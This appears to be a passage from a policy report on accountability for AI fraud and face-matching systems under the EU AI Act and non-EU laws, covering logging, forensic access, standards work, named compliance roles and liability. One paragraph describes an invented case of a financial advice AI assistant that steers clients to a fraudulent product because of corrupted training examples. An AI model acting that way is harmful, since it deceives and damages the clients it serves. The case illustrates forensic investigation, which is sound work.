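Janssen's argument is close to true by definition, because Janssen assumes a log that lacks certain details and then shows that nobody can recover them from it. If organisations' logs already contain those details, the test is correct but not very useful, as Janssen acknowledges. An experiment is supposed to settle this by giving three panels of experts the same cases, one with a plain log, one with a log that also shows how events are connected, and one with a record that adds the legal categories. If the panel with the plain log does as well as the panel with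 the full record, Janssen's claim fails. The July 2026 report describes the design but has no results.

The test also applies only to yes-or-no questions about particular events. Whether a system discriminates depends on many cases, so even a perfect record of the pharmacy search would not have revealed the bias in the British software, which took tests on many faces to find. A complete record can still be false, for example if reviewers routinely tick a box to say they worked alone, whether or not they did.

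### Running the search again

A defence expert might want to repeat the search and see whether the software still picks the same man. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) explains that this can be hard because how much an investigator can prove depends on their access to the system. The company that built a model has its internal parameters and training data. An organisation that uses the model usually has only logs and settings, and an outside regulator may have only inputs and outputs.

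They illustrate this with an invented case in which an AI assistant at a financial advice firm starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The company behind the model traces the behaviour with high confidence to corrupted training examples. The advice firm uses its logs to rule out some other causes with medium confidence. The regulator can show that the assistant behaved badly but cannot find the cause, partly because the company has since updated the model.

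Evidence also disappears at different speeds. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank nine kinds by how long they last, from the contents of the processor's memory, which may vanish within a single request, to the training data. Logs come fifth. The longest-lasting evidence is often the best for explaining what went wrong, but the model's developer usually holds it, and the people who were harmed can't get access to it.

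In their view, what is missing is "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between an output and the exact model, settings and data that produced it. The AI Act does not define such a link, and the four compulsory fields for a face match do not include the software version. If the supplier updates the software in May, an expert who repeats the pharmacy search in September may get a different score and be unable to tell whether the original match was wrong or the update changed the score.

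Dehghantanha and Homayoun have not tried their method on real investigations, and their example, a chatbot, is harder to reproduce than most detection systems because it can answer the same question in two ways. A conventional fraud or face-matching model normally gives the same score for the same input, so an organisation that keeps the old version of the model, the input, the settings and the database can usually reproduce a flag. The reviewer's decision cannot be reproduced this way. Unless Novak writes down her reasons at the time, an investigator will have to depend on her memory of one face among hundreds.

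### What a fuller record looks like in practice

Scania, the Swedish truck maker, is developing software that monitors a vehicle's internal network and flags traffic that looks like a cyberattack. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) used this software as a case study in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*. They broke the Act's requirements into 66 checks and worked out what many of them would mean for this system.

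The resulting plan for records goes well beyond Article 12. Scania would log every detection, the rules that triggered it, the explanation shown to the engineer for review, and any occasion when the system fell back on a simpler method. It would also keep versions of the models, rules, data-processing code and datasets, and note who changed what, when and why. An investigator could then trace an alert to the model that produced it and the recordings used to train that model. Logging the explanation is especially useful because it preserves the information the reviewer was given. In a benefits office, it would show whether a case handler saw "three changes of address" or only a score of 87.

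The case study does not prove that the plan works. Its table mixes Scania's current practices with recommended ones, and nobody tried to reconstruct an old alert. The case study calls for retention periods but specifies none. Article 12 may not bind the system directly, since most of the Act's duties do not apply to vehicles, which have their own safety laws. Vehicle traffic reveals much less about people than benefit files do, so Scania can store more of it with fewer privacy concerns.

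Other organisations may fall short in more basic ways. Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *ComplianceAtlas*, from the travel technology company Amadeus, list five ways in which logging can fail:

- the system does not record all the relevant kinds of event;
- entries lack important fields, such as the output or the operator's identity;
- the organisation deletes logs before six months have passed;
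- staff record events by hand, or only for a sample of cases;
- the log does not show which version of the system produced a result.

They built an AI tool to find these and other failings in organisations' answers to compliance questionnaires, and tested it on 41 answers about nine systems. The tool scored 0.83 out of 1 at identifying the exact type of failing, against 0.53 for the best alternative. It made no mistakes about retention periods, where it only had to compare a number with six months. The sample is small, and the tool checks what an organisation writes about its logs, not the logs themselves. The list also goes further than the law in places. It treats the output and the operator's identity as mandatory for high-risk systems in general, but Article 12 prescribes no fields for most of them.

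Storing better records need not cost much. At two kilobytes per entry, a log of one million payments would take up about two gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Reviewers' time costs more. If each reason takes 30 seconds to write down, recording reasons for the 10,890 flags in the earlier bank example would add about 91 hours to the roughly 900 hours of review. That is a substantial expense, but the written reasons give the bank evidence that somebody thought about each case.

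### Where the technical standards stand

A technical standard could turn the vague phrase "events relevant for" into a list of fields. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are working on this through a joint committee, JTC 21. One of its drafts, prEN 18229-1, is meant to cover logging, transparency and human oversight.

The European standards supporting the AI Act are late. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) promised the key standards by the last quarter of 2026 and asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The following month, at a meeting in Copenhagen, the Commission again pressed the committee drafting the standards to deliver, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which takes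 part in the committee, reported in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026) that work had sped up considerably by February. Even so, providers still had no official European standard on logging or oversight in October 2026.

Buscemi and colleagues use ISO/IEC 24970, an international standards project on logging, as a reference for operational logs. A provider can borrow from it, but following an international standard does not by itself create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act. The Commission must first publish a reference to a European harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, is no substitute either because, as Janssen points out, an auditor can certify that a company manages its AI properly without checking whether its records could prove any particular fact.

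The public has had little chance to follow this work. Corporate Europe Observatory, which the European Commission describes as a civil society organisation, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho singled out the complaint that outsiders cannot see the committee's agendas, minutes or membership list. The Court of Justice had ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards, but had not decided whether the same applies to documents about how they are written.

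Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration, because the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account and reviews the substance of each standard before approving it (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). But she asked the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies more transparent, and added a series of suggestions, which the Commission does not have to follow. If it doesn't, the committee could decide that a log needs no field for a reviewer's reasons, and people these systems flag would have no way to find out who argued for leaving it out.

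## Who must be named as accountable?

The sample record of the pharmacy search names only Keller and Novak, the two officers who verified the match. The EU AI Act requires their names in the log, but not the name of whoever bought the software, set its threshold or decided how many matches two officers should check in a shift. The Act places its duties on organisations and creates no general role of AI officer. Several other laws that apply to detection systems require a named person, and some let regulators fine that person or ban them from management.

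### What the AI Act requires instead of an AI officer

The Act comes closest to requiring a named role in Article 17, which requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system: written policies and procedures for complying with the Act. In Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, Article 17(1)(m) requires this system to include an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. The framework must cover every other part of the quality system, including testing, data management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

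At a company that sells benefit-fraud software, the framework might make the head of data science responsible for testing and a product manager for following up agencies' complaints. An authority investigating a faulty system could then find out whose job it was to notice the fault. But the framework is an internal document. Article 17 does not require the responsible people to be senior or independent, and a provider could apparently list job titles without names. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring system does not need a separate framework, because it can meet the requirement by following the governance rules of financial services law.

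The provider must also sign a declaration that its system complies with EU law, and the declaration gives the signatory's name and function. Signing does not create any personal duty under the Act.

Deployers have no equivalent of Article 17. A benefits agency must assign competent people to oversee the software, but it need not name anyone responsible for those people's workload. Deployers that must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights have to describe their internal governance and complaint arrangements, but an agency could arguably do that by naming a department.

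Constantino (2025), in *Accountable AI*, notes that the Act never defines accountability, although a recital endorses expert guidelines that describe it as responsibility for an AI system's outcomes. Constantino argues that both the developer and the deployer must answer for those outcomes. The developer must build a system that people can control, and the deployer must control it. Otherwise both may blame the software, which cannot be held to account. The chapter's examples include SyRI, a Dutch system that combined tax, housing, work and benefits data to score people's risk of welfare fraud. A court found it unlawful in 2020, partly because the government would not reveal how it worked. Responsibility needs to be divided between developer and deployer, but in a case like SyRI, where the state ran the whole scheme, that division would not identify the official who should have stopped it.

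### When a deployer becomes the provider

A deployer can become the provider after a sale. Under Article 25, this happens when an agency rebrands a high-risk system, gives ordinary software a high-risk purpose, or makes an unplanned change that affects a high-risk system's compliance or purpose. If the agency only rebrands the system, a contract can allocate the duties differently.

Suppose the instructions for a benefit-fraud system allow thresholds between 60 and 90. An agency that lowers its threshold from 80 to 70 remains a deployer. If the agency retrains the model on its own old cases, a change the provider never planned for, and the false positive rate doubles, the agency has probably become the provider. It then needs its own technical documentation, quality management system and accountability framework.

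The original provider stops being the provider of that particular system but must help the new provider. The 2026 amendments specify that this help includes technical documentation good enough to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The original provider doesn't have to supply any of this if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. An agency that ignores such a term and uses a bank's payment-fraud tool on benefit claims could take on all the provider's duties without getting any of the vendor's documents.

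### The named roles compared

| Role | Who holds it | Independence | Can the authorities punish the holder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance manager, EU money-laundering rules | A member of the firm's management body | None, as part of management | Yes, with fines and temporary management bans |
| Compliance officer, EU money-laundering rules | A person of high standing whom the management body appoints | Protection from retaliation; the supervisor hears of any removal | Yes, if responsible for a breach |
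| Head of compliance, Digital Services Act | An independent senior manager at a very large platform | Direct access to the management body, which must approve any removal | No, fines fall on the platform |
| Data protection officer, GDPR | An employee or outside contractor | Takes no instructions; the organisation may not dismiss the officer for doing the job | Not for the organisation's breaches |
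| Person responsible for regulatory compliance, medical devices | A qualified employee, or a contractor at a small firm | Must suffer no disadvantage for doing the job | Not under the EU regulation itself; national law may differ |
| Management body, NIS2 | The leaders of essential and important organisations | None | Yes, under national law |
| Management body, DORA | The leaders of a financial firm | None | Yes, under national law |
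| Senior manager, British financial regulation | An executive whom the regulators have approved | None | Yes, with fines and bans |
| Accountable person, Ofcom's codes | Someone who answers to the service's top governing body | None specified | Not merely for holding the role |
| Anti-money-laundering officer, US banks | A person the bank designates | Examiners expect it | Yes, with civil and criminal penalties |
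| Chief AI officer, US federal agencies | A senior official | None specified | No special penalty |

### Two named people for money laundering

From July 2027, firms covered by the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation will need a compliance manager and a compliance officer. One person may hold both posts if the firm's size and business justify it. According to KPMG's *How the anti money laundering regulation impacts the internal governance* (2025), the regulation places more emphasis on the skills and tasks of both roles than the previous rules did.

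The compliance manager is a member of the body that runs the firm. The regulation's *Article 11 Compliance functions* (Springlex, 2024) requires the manager to make sure that the firm's controls match its risks and have enough people and resources, and to receive reports of serious weaknesses. This addresses the staffing problem that the AI Act leaves open. If 10,000 alerts pile up because a bank employs six analysts, an identified member of its management has failed in a legal duty.

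The compliance officer runs the controls day to day and reports suspicious transactions to the authorities. The firm must prevent its commercial interests from undermining the officer's decisions. Under the official text on EUR-Lex, a firm that removes its compliance officer must tell the supervisor whether the removal was related to the officer's work, and the officer can give the supervisor their own account.

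The regulation also keeps a firm fully liable for tasks it outsources, and bars it from outsourcing the decision on a customer's risk profile or the approval of the criteria for detecting suspicious transactions. A bank that buys monitoring software must therefore approve the software's detection criteria itself. That is straightforward for a rule such as "flag cash deposits above €9,000", but a machine-learning model may have no readable list of criteria. The bank could presumably approve the model's inputs, test results and threshold instead. The EU's anti-money-laundering authority must issue guidelines on outsourcing by 10 July 2027, the day the main rules start to apply, so firms may have to sign contracts before the guidelines are published.

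Supervisors will be able to punish individuals as well as firms. Springlex's *Article 53 General provisions* (2024), from the accompanying directive, extends fines to senior management and anyone else responsible for the breach under national law. Its definition of senior management includes employees with enough knowledge and seniority to affect the firm's exposure to risk, which would normally include the compliance officer. Springlex's *Article 56 Administrative measures* (2024) also requires that supervisors be able to ban responsible individuals temporarily from managing such firms, as the 2015 directive already did. Countries have until 10 July 2027 to put the new directive into national law, according to CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile*.

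### Officers who check but do not decide

Three other EU laws name someone to check on the organisation from the inside, and protect that person instead of threatening them.

The GDPR requires a data protection officer at every public authority except courts acting as courts, and at companies whose core activities involve monitoring people regularly, systematically and on a large scale. A benefits agency needs one, and a large bank very likely does too. The officer advises the organisation, monitors its compliance and deals with the regulator, but has no veto. Organisations should be careful about making this officer responsible for AI as well. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023, in X-FAB Dresden, that a data protection officer cannot hold another post that involves deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data. An officer who also chose the threshold of a fraud-detection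 system, for example, would be checking their own decision.

The Digital Services Act requires a compliance function only at very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 41, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, the function must be independent of the platform's operations, and the platform must give regulators the name of the function's head. The function monitors systemic risks, such as moderation software that suppresses lawful speech, but does not decide whether to restore an individual user's deleted post. Its head has less job protection than a bank's compliance officer. The management body, which the head may have to criticise, approves the head's removal, and Article 41 does not require the platform to explain the removal to a regulator.

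Medical device law gives its named person the duties most closely tied to the product. Software that flags suspected tumours is usually a medical device, so its manufacturer needs a "person responsible for regulatory compliance". *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) requires this person to have a relevant degree and a year's experience in regulatory affairs or quality management for medical devices, or four years of such experience. They must ensure that someone checks each device properly before release, that the documentation is up to date and that the company reports serious incidents.

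The manufacturer remains responsible for the device. MDCG's *Guidance on Article 15 of the medical device regulation (MDR)* (2023), by a group representing EU member states, suggests that the person might audit or sample the manufacturer's checks, and advises that having a document does not by itself prove compliance. It also recommends that the person tell the manufacturer if they cannot do their job. Makers of benefit-fraud software do not have to appoint such a person, although people can lose income because of their product.

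This role may soon become weaker. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed abolishing the minimum qualifications and no longer requiring smaller firms to have the person continuously available, according to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*. The proposal was still open to change in September 2026, according to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*.

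### Boards under the EU's cybersecurity laws

NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, and DORA, its regulation on the digital resilience of financial firms, make the management body itself responsible, rather than a specialist. Under NIS2, the management body must approve and oversee the organisation's cybersecurity measures and take training, and its members can be liable for failures. As a last resort, authorities can seek a temporary ban on the chief executive of an essential private organisation, such as a large energy company. DORA, which has applied since January 2025, gives a financial firm's management body ultimate responsibility for technology risk, including risk from outside suppliers.

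Both laws mainly concern whether systems are secure and keep working. A bank's directors may be held accountable under DORA if its fraud-detection service goes down for a day, but probably not if the service runs without interruption and flags thousands of innocent customers.

### Britain: executives with defined responsibilities

Britain's Senior Managers Regime, introduced for banks in 2016 and later extended to most financial firms, comes closest to making an executive answer for a detection system. Regulators approve each senior manager, who has a written statement of responsibilities. When a firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can punish the manager if it proves that the manager didn't take the steps a person in that position could reasonably have taken.

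Regulators have already used the regime to penalise a manager who relied too heavily on a technology supplier. When the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform in 2018, many lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620, partly because he had not obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready. A manager who accepted a vendor's accuracy figures for fraud software without testing them on the bank's own customers could be in a similar position.

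There is no separate senior manager for AI. When the regulators asked the industry about AI governance in 2022, most respondents thought the existing structures were enough. The Financial Conduct Authority has identified the executives in charge of operations and risk as responsible for AI. This prevents other executives from shifting blame to a dedicated AI officer, but it leaves those responsible unsure how much they need to understand about a model they did not build. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the authority to provide guidance by the end of the year on the level of assurance it expects from senior managers.

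Online services face a lighter requirement. The communications regulator, Ofcom, recommends in its codes under the Online Safety Act that services where users share content should name a person accountable to their top governing body for the duties on illegal content and complaints. Being accountable means having to explain and justify decisions to that body. Following the codes counts as complying with the Act, but a service may choose to comply in another way. The named person does not become personally liable for wrongly deleted posts. Managers can be prosecuted for separate offences, for example if they fail to prevent the company from ignoring Ofcom's demands for information.

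### The United States: a fine over capped alerts

American banks must designate someone to run their anti-money-laundering programme, and the Bank Secrecy Act allows penalties against directors, officers and employees who wilfully break its rules.

U.S. Bank limited the number of alerts its monitoring software produced, partly to suit the number of staff available to review them. When employees tested transactions just below the cut-off, they found many that were suspicious, and the bank stopped the tests. In 2020 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the US Treasury, imposed a $450,000 penalty on Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, who had been warned that the caps were dangerous and the team overstretched. The regulator penalized him because he could have changed the system, and did not pursue the analysts who never saw the missing alerts.

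An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires each federal agency to have a chief AI officer, whose job is to promote AI as well as manage its risks. These officers can waive some of the required safeguards for an AI system if they explain why in writing and report the waiver. Having a named officer makes it easier to find out who approved a waiver. But an officer whose job includes promoting AI has a reason to grant waivers, and the memorandum contains nothing like the protection against commercial pressure that a European bank must give its compliance officer.

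### Who pays when a wrong flag causes harm?

Regulators' fines don't compensate the person a system flagged. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make compensation easier to claim. Under the directive, courts could have ordered the providers and users of high-risk systems to disclose evidence, and in some cases would have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission dropped the proposal from its work programme in February 2025, and *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) finds no successor under discussion.

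What remains at EU level is mainly the new Product Liability Directive, due in national law by 9 December 2026, which covers products that reach the market after that date. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not careless. Claimants who present a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. The directive also shifts part of the burden of proof. The court must presume a defect if:

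- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred;
- the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

If the product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the harm. It must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. A recital gives the example of a product that cannot log its operation as the law requires, so a provider that neglects logging may weaken its defence.

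These rules are much less useful to flagged people than they look, because the directive covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover discrimination by itself or purely financial losses, such as the week's income a trader loses when software freezes her account. A benefit claimant who develops diagnosed depression after a false accusation might have a claim, but would still need to show that the system was defective. One false positive is poor evidence of a defect, since even a system that works exactly as described flags some innocent people.

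The directive is also aimed at manufacturers and others in the supply chain, not at an agency that set the threshold too low or hired too few reviewers. A claimant suing the agency is usually better off using the GDPR, which allows compensation for financial loss and distress if the agency broke data protection law, for example by stopping payments without the human review that Article 22 requires. Otherwise the claimant depends on national law and may have to prove that somebody was careless.

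Deployers can protect themselves by contract, but Bauer points out that an agency can check that a supplier has assigned and trained reviewers, but not easily that those reviewers could catch an error. A supplier could show confidence by promising to pay if they fail. If each failure costs the agency €100,000 and it can prove only half of them, the supplier must pay €200,000 per proven failure to cover the agency's losses on average. Some courts cut payments that exceed the actual loss. English courts may enforce a larger sum if it protects a legitimate interest, but Bauer knows of no court that has recognised maintaining human oversight as one. The figures in Bauer's model are calibrated, not measured, so they cannot show how common the problem is, though the basic arithmetic holds wherever failures are hard to prove.

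### Does the blame fall on the nearest human?

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, named this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Designers, managers, software and operators share control, but the public and the courts still look for a person who was in charge, and the operator is the easiest to find.

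One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but the operators thought it had closed because of an indicator light that showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators. Elish also discusses Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot returned control to pilots with little practice flying by hand in such conditions.

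These are selected cases, so they do not show how often operators are blamed unfairly. Operators can also be at fault. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and failing to guard against their growing inattention. Prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

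The AI Act's record-keeping rules could produce the same result. If the police arrest the wrong man in the pharmacy case, the log will show that Keller and Novak confirmed the match (and when, if the force records more than the minimum), but not that a manager had given them forty matches to check that morning. A force that records its reviewers' decisions should also record who set their caseload and the threshold.

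### The case for personal responsibility

Holding only organisations liable would be one answer to Elish, but an executive who ignored a warning may then lose nothing, because shareholders bear a company's fine and taxpayers bear a public agency's. When many people contribute to a decision, each can also honestly say that it was somebody else's. Assigning responsibility afterwards can take years. The Robodebt scheme ended in 2019, but the Australian Public Service Commission did not announce until September 2024 that twelve current and former officials, including two former department heads, had breached the public service's code of conduct. Some had already left and could no longer be dismissed.

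Naming a senior person in advance gives staff someone to warn and a regulator someone to question. It works only if that person can change the threshold, hire reviewers and switch the system off. Without those powers, they would take the blame for failures they could not prevent. The penalty should also depend on what the person knew and could have done, as it does under the British regime, or careful people will refuse the job.

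Personal liability can also harm innocent customers. LaFontaine was penalised for alerts that the bank did not raise, and a compliance officer who remembers this has a strong reason to lower the threshold, report more customers and close more accounts, which harms the customers who are wrongly flagged. The EU's new money-laundering rules could correct this to some extent, because the same regulation also sets conditions on automated decisions. A supervisor could therefore punish a manager for letting software drop customers without meaningful human intervention, as well as for missing criminals. How much the named roles protect innocent customers will depend on whether supervisors use that power.

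## What do major frameworks outside the EU require?

Outside the EU, the rules on flags come from privacy statutes, instructions to government departments, court rulings and guidance that nobody has to follow. Some cover only public bodies, and one, Colorado's new law, does not start until January 2027. This was the position in early December 2026:

| Framework | Status | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|
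| US memorandum M-25-21 | In force; the deadline for its main safeguards passed in April 2026 | Federal agencies |
| US guidance on model risk | Current since April 2026; not binding | Banks, mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| California's rules on automated decisions | In force, but existing users have until 1 January 2027 to comply | Larger businesses |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Signed in May 2026; starts on 1 January 2027 | Developers and deployers |
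| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Automated-decision rules in force since February 2026 | Public and private organisations |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | In force since 2019; last revised in June 2025 | Federal departments |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026, with fines on hold for at least a year | AI businesses |
| China's Personal Information Protection Law | In force since November 2021 | Public and private organisations |

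### American federal agencies

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued Memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI and gave agencies a year to introduce them. An agency must now stop using a high-impact system that lacks the safeguards, unless its chief AI officer has waived them.

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) treats AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety or access to public services. It presumes that a federal agency's software is high-impact if it detects fraud against government services, identifies criminal suspects, monitors social media or detects weapons and violent activity. This list is wider than the EU's in places. For example, it includes weapon detectors, which the European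 Commission's draft guidelines leave outside the high-risk category.

As in the EU, putting a person between the flag and the decision does not take a system out of the high-impact category. But the words "principal basis" leave room for a benefits agency to argue that its fraud score only sends a claim to a caseworker, who then decides on the documents. OMB accepts that AI can form part of a process in a high-impact area without being high-impact itself. An official who concludes that a system is not high-impact must notify the chief AI officer in writing, and the agency must publish a summary with the justification. The agency's argument should fail if the flag suspends the claimant's payments, because the score is then the only basis for the suspension.

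The memorandum covers anything that uses machine learning, however simple the model, but not software that only follows rules written by people. A scheme like Robodebt, which issued automated debt notices in Australia, could therefore fall outside it.

For high-impact systems, agencies must ensure human oversight "suitable" for the use and periodically train operators on the system they use. They do not have to have a person review every flag. They must give people affected by a decision access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate", and can use their existing appeals process for this. A claimant who loses a benefit because of a false positive will therefore often get a human review only after payments have stopped.

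The agency must write an impact assessment before it deploys a system, covering the system's purpose, the quality of its data and its possible effects on privacy and civil rights. An agency reviewer who did not help develop the system comments on the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk signs it. Investigators can therefore learn who approved the system, which EU logs do not have to record. But the safeguards do not require a log of individual flags or set a retention period, so general federal records law determines how long an agency keeps its case records.

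Intelligence agencies are exempt, as are pilot projects of limited scale and duration if the chief AI officer certifies them, but fraud detection is not. The officer can also waive a safeguard for a particular system if the safeguard would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An agency with 10,000 flags to review and six caseworkers might well describe human review that way. It would have to report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and certify each year that the waiver is still justified.

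### American banks

The memorandum binds only federal agencies, so it does not cover a bank's fraud detector. In April 2026 the three main federal bank regulators replaced the model risk guidance that banks had used since 2011. In its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew a 2021 statement on how the old guidance applied to anti-money-laundering software. Regulators will not criticize banks solely for not following the new guidance, but they can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe banking.

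The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* covers statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic. This includes conventional fraud scores but excludes fixed rules such as "flag every transfer above $10,000," even though such rules can also freeze accounts.

The guidance recommends testing a model before its first use, comparing its output with actual outcomes, and exposing it to "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get things changed. For a fraud model, the challenger might be someone outside the fraud team who compares last quarter's flags with the confirmed frauds, finds that precision has fallen to 3%, and can get the threshold raised. The guidance recommends the same scrutiny for models that a bank buys, even if the vendor will not disclose the code.

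None of this requires anyone to review an individual customer's case. The guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, which most naturally means the bank's own losses. On that reading, locking an innocent customer out of her money for a week matters only to the extent that she sues or moves to another bank, so a bank could have an excellent model risk programme and still treat her badly.

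The guidance says that adequate documentation helps, but sets no period for keeping it. The Bank Secrecy Act rules do require a bank to keep each suspicious activity report and its supporting documents for five years. In October 2025 the regulators confirmed that a bank does not have to document a decision not to report. The EU will require banks to document these decisions from July 2027. An American examiner asking why analysts dismissed 9,000 alerts may have only the notes the bank chose to keep.

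In November, the OCC (2026) published a separate framework for its examiners on generative and agentic AI. It calls AI "super intelligence" because President Trump signed an order in September to replace the older term, according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The framework lists fraud detection among the uses examiners may review. Its basic advice is to match controls to the consequences of failure, not to technical sophistication, so a simple agent that can initiate payments may need closer control than an advanced model that drafts internal memos.

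Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the OCC framework also distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves an output before the bank uses it, from a human on the loop. The choice may depend on how serious and reversible the action is and how many cases there are. For payments, that would support monitoring by a human on the loop for a short hold and prior approval for closing an account. The framework creates no enforceable requirements, so a bank can choose otherwise.

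Examiners still ask about AI. According to Tolomia (2026), which cites a Reuters report, the OCC and the Federal Reserve now raise it in every routine examination, including its use in sanctions screening, but mostly to gather facts. A bank with nobody overseeing its detector would face difficult questions, even if no rule required that oversight.

### California

California's privacy regulator has written rules for automated decision-making technology under the state's consumer privacy law. The rules took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Significant decisions are those that provide or deny financial services, housing, education, work or healthcare.

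California's rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if the person making the decision knows how to interpret the output, reviews it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This is close to the European idea of meaningful involvement, but California has written the test into the rules themselves, which should make it clearer to businesses what they must do.

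Suppose a delivery company's software deactivates a courier for suspected fraud. The rules do not apply if a trained employee first looked at the trip records and was free to keep the courier on. If the software acted alone, the company must have notified the courier beforehand and must explain on request how the technology reached the result. It must also offer either an opt-out from automated decisions or an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the outcome. Nearly all companies that look for fraud will choose the appeal, because couriers who are committing fraud would otherwise be the first to opt out.

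Fraud and security tools have no general exemption, but a business may omit from its notices and explanations any details that would help people defeat its fraud controls or compromise security. Firewalls, spam filters and anti-malware programs are outside the definition as long as they do not replace a human decision.

The largest gap is in banking. The privacy law exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law. That includes most of the information a bank holds about its account holders. Payment monitoring is therefore mostly outside the rules, although financial services are on the list of significant decisions. The rules will matter more to employers, landlords and gig platforms.

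A business that uses the technology for significant decisions must also assess the risks and keep each assessment for five years or for as long as the processing continues, whichever is longer. It must keep records of consumers' requests for two years. Separate state rules on employment discrimination require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. A courier flagged by the software may therefore have a better chance of finding out why if the law treats him as an employee.

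### Colorado

Colorado passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. Elon Musk's xAI challenged the law in court, and Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement while the court considered xAI's request for an injunction. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189. The old act would have taken effect on 30 June (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

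Colorado's new law applies when automated technology "materially influences" a consequential decision about a consumer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado rewrites its AI law before it takes effect* (2026) lists the areas covered, including lending and other financial services, insurance, housing, education, employment and essential government services. The technology must process personal data and produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or classifications, which include fraud flags.

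Colorado's "materially influence" covers much more than California's "replace". Suppose a landlord's software flags a tenant's payslip as forged, and an employee examines the payslip, agrees and turns the tenant down. In California, the rules don't apply if the employee's review is careful enough. In Colorado, the flag may still have influenced the decision, because the employee might never have questioned the payslip without it. The tenant can therefore expect human review under Colorado's law, but the landlord can't use that review to avoid the law.

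But the legislature also removed the parts of the 2024 act that would have shown whether a system was faulty. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that developers and deployers no longer have a positive duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) adds that they no longer have to carry out impact assessments. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* summarizes the remaining requirements as mainly transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. A rejected tenant can contest her own case, but if the software flags payslips from small immigrant-owned employers five times as often as others, she is unlikely to discover it and the landlord no longer has to check for it.

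Colorado's 2024 act exempted anti-fraud software without face recognition unless the software was a substantial factor in a consequential decision. A company that was relying on this exemption should check what the new statute excludes. The attorney general must also adopt rules on the disclosure requirements by 1 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*. The law takes effect the same day, so companies may have very little time to adapt their notices.

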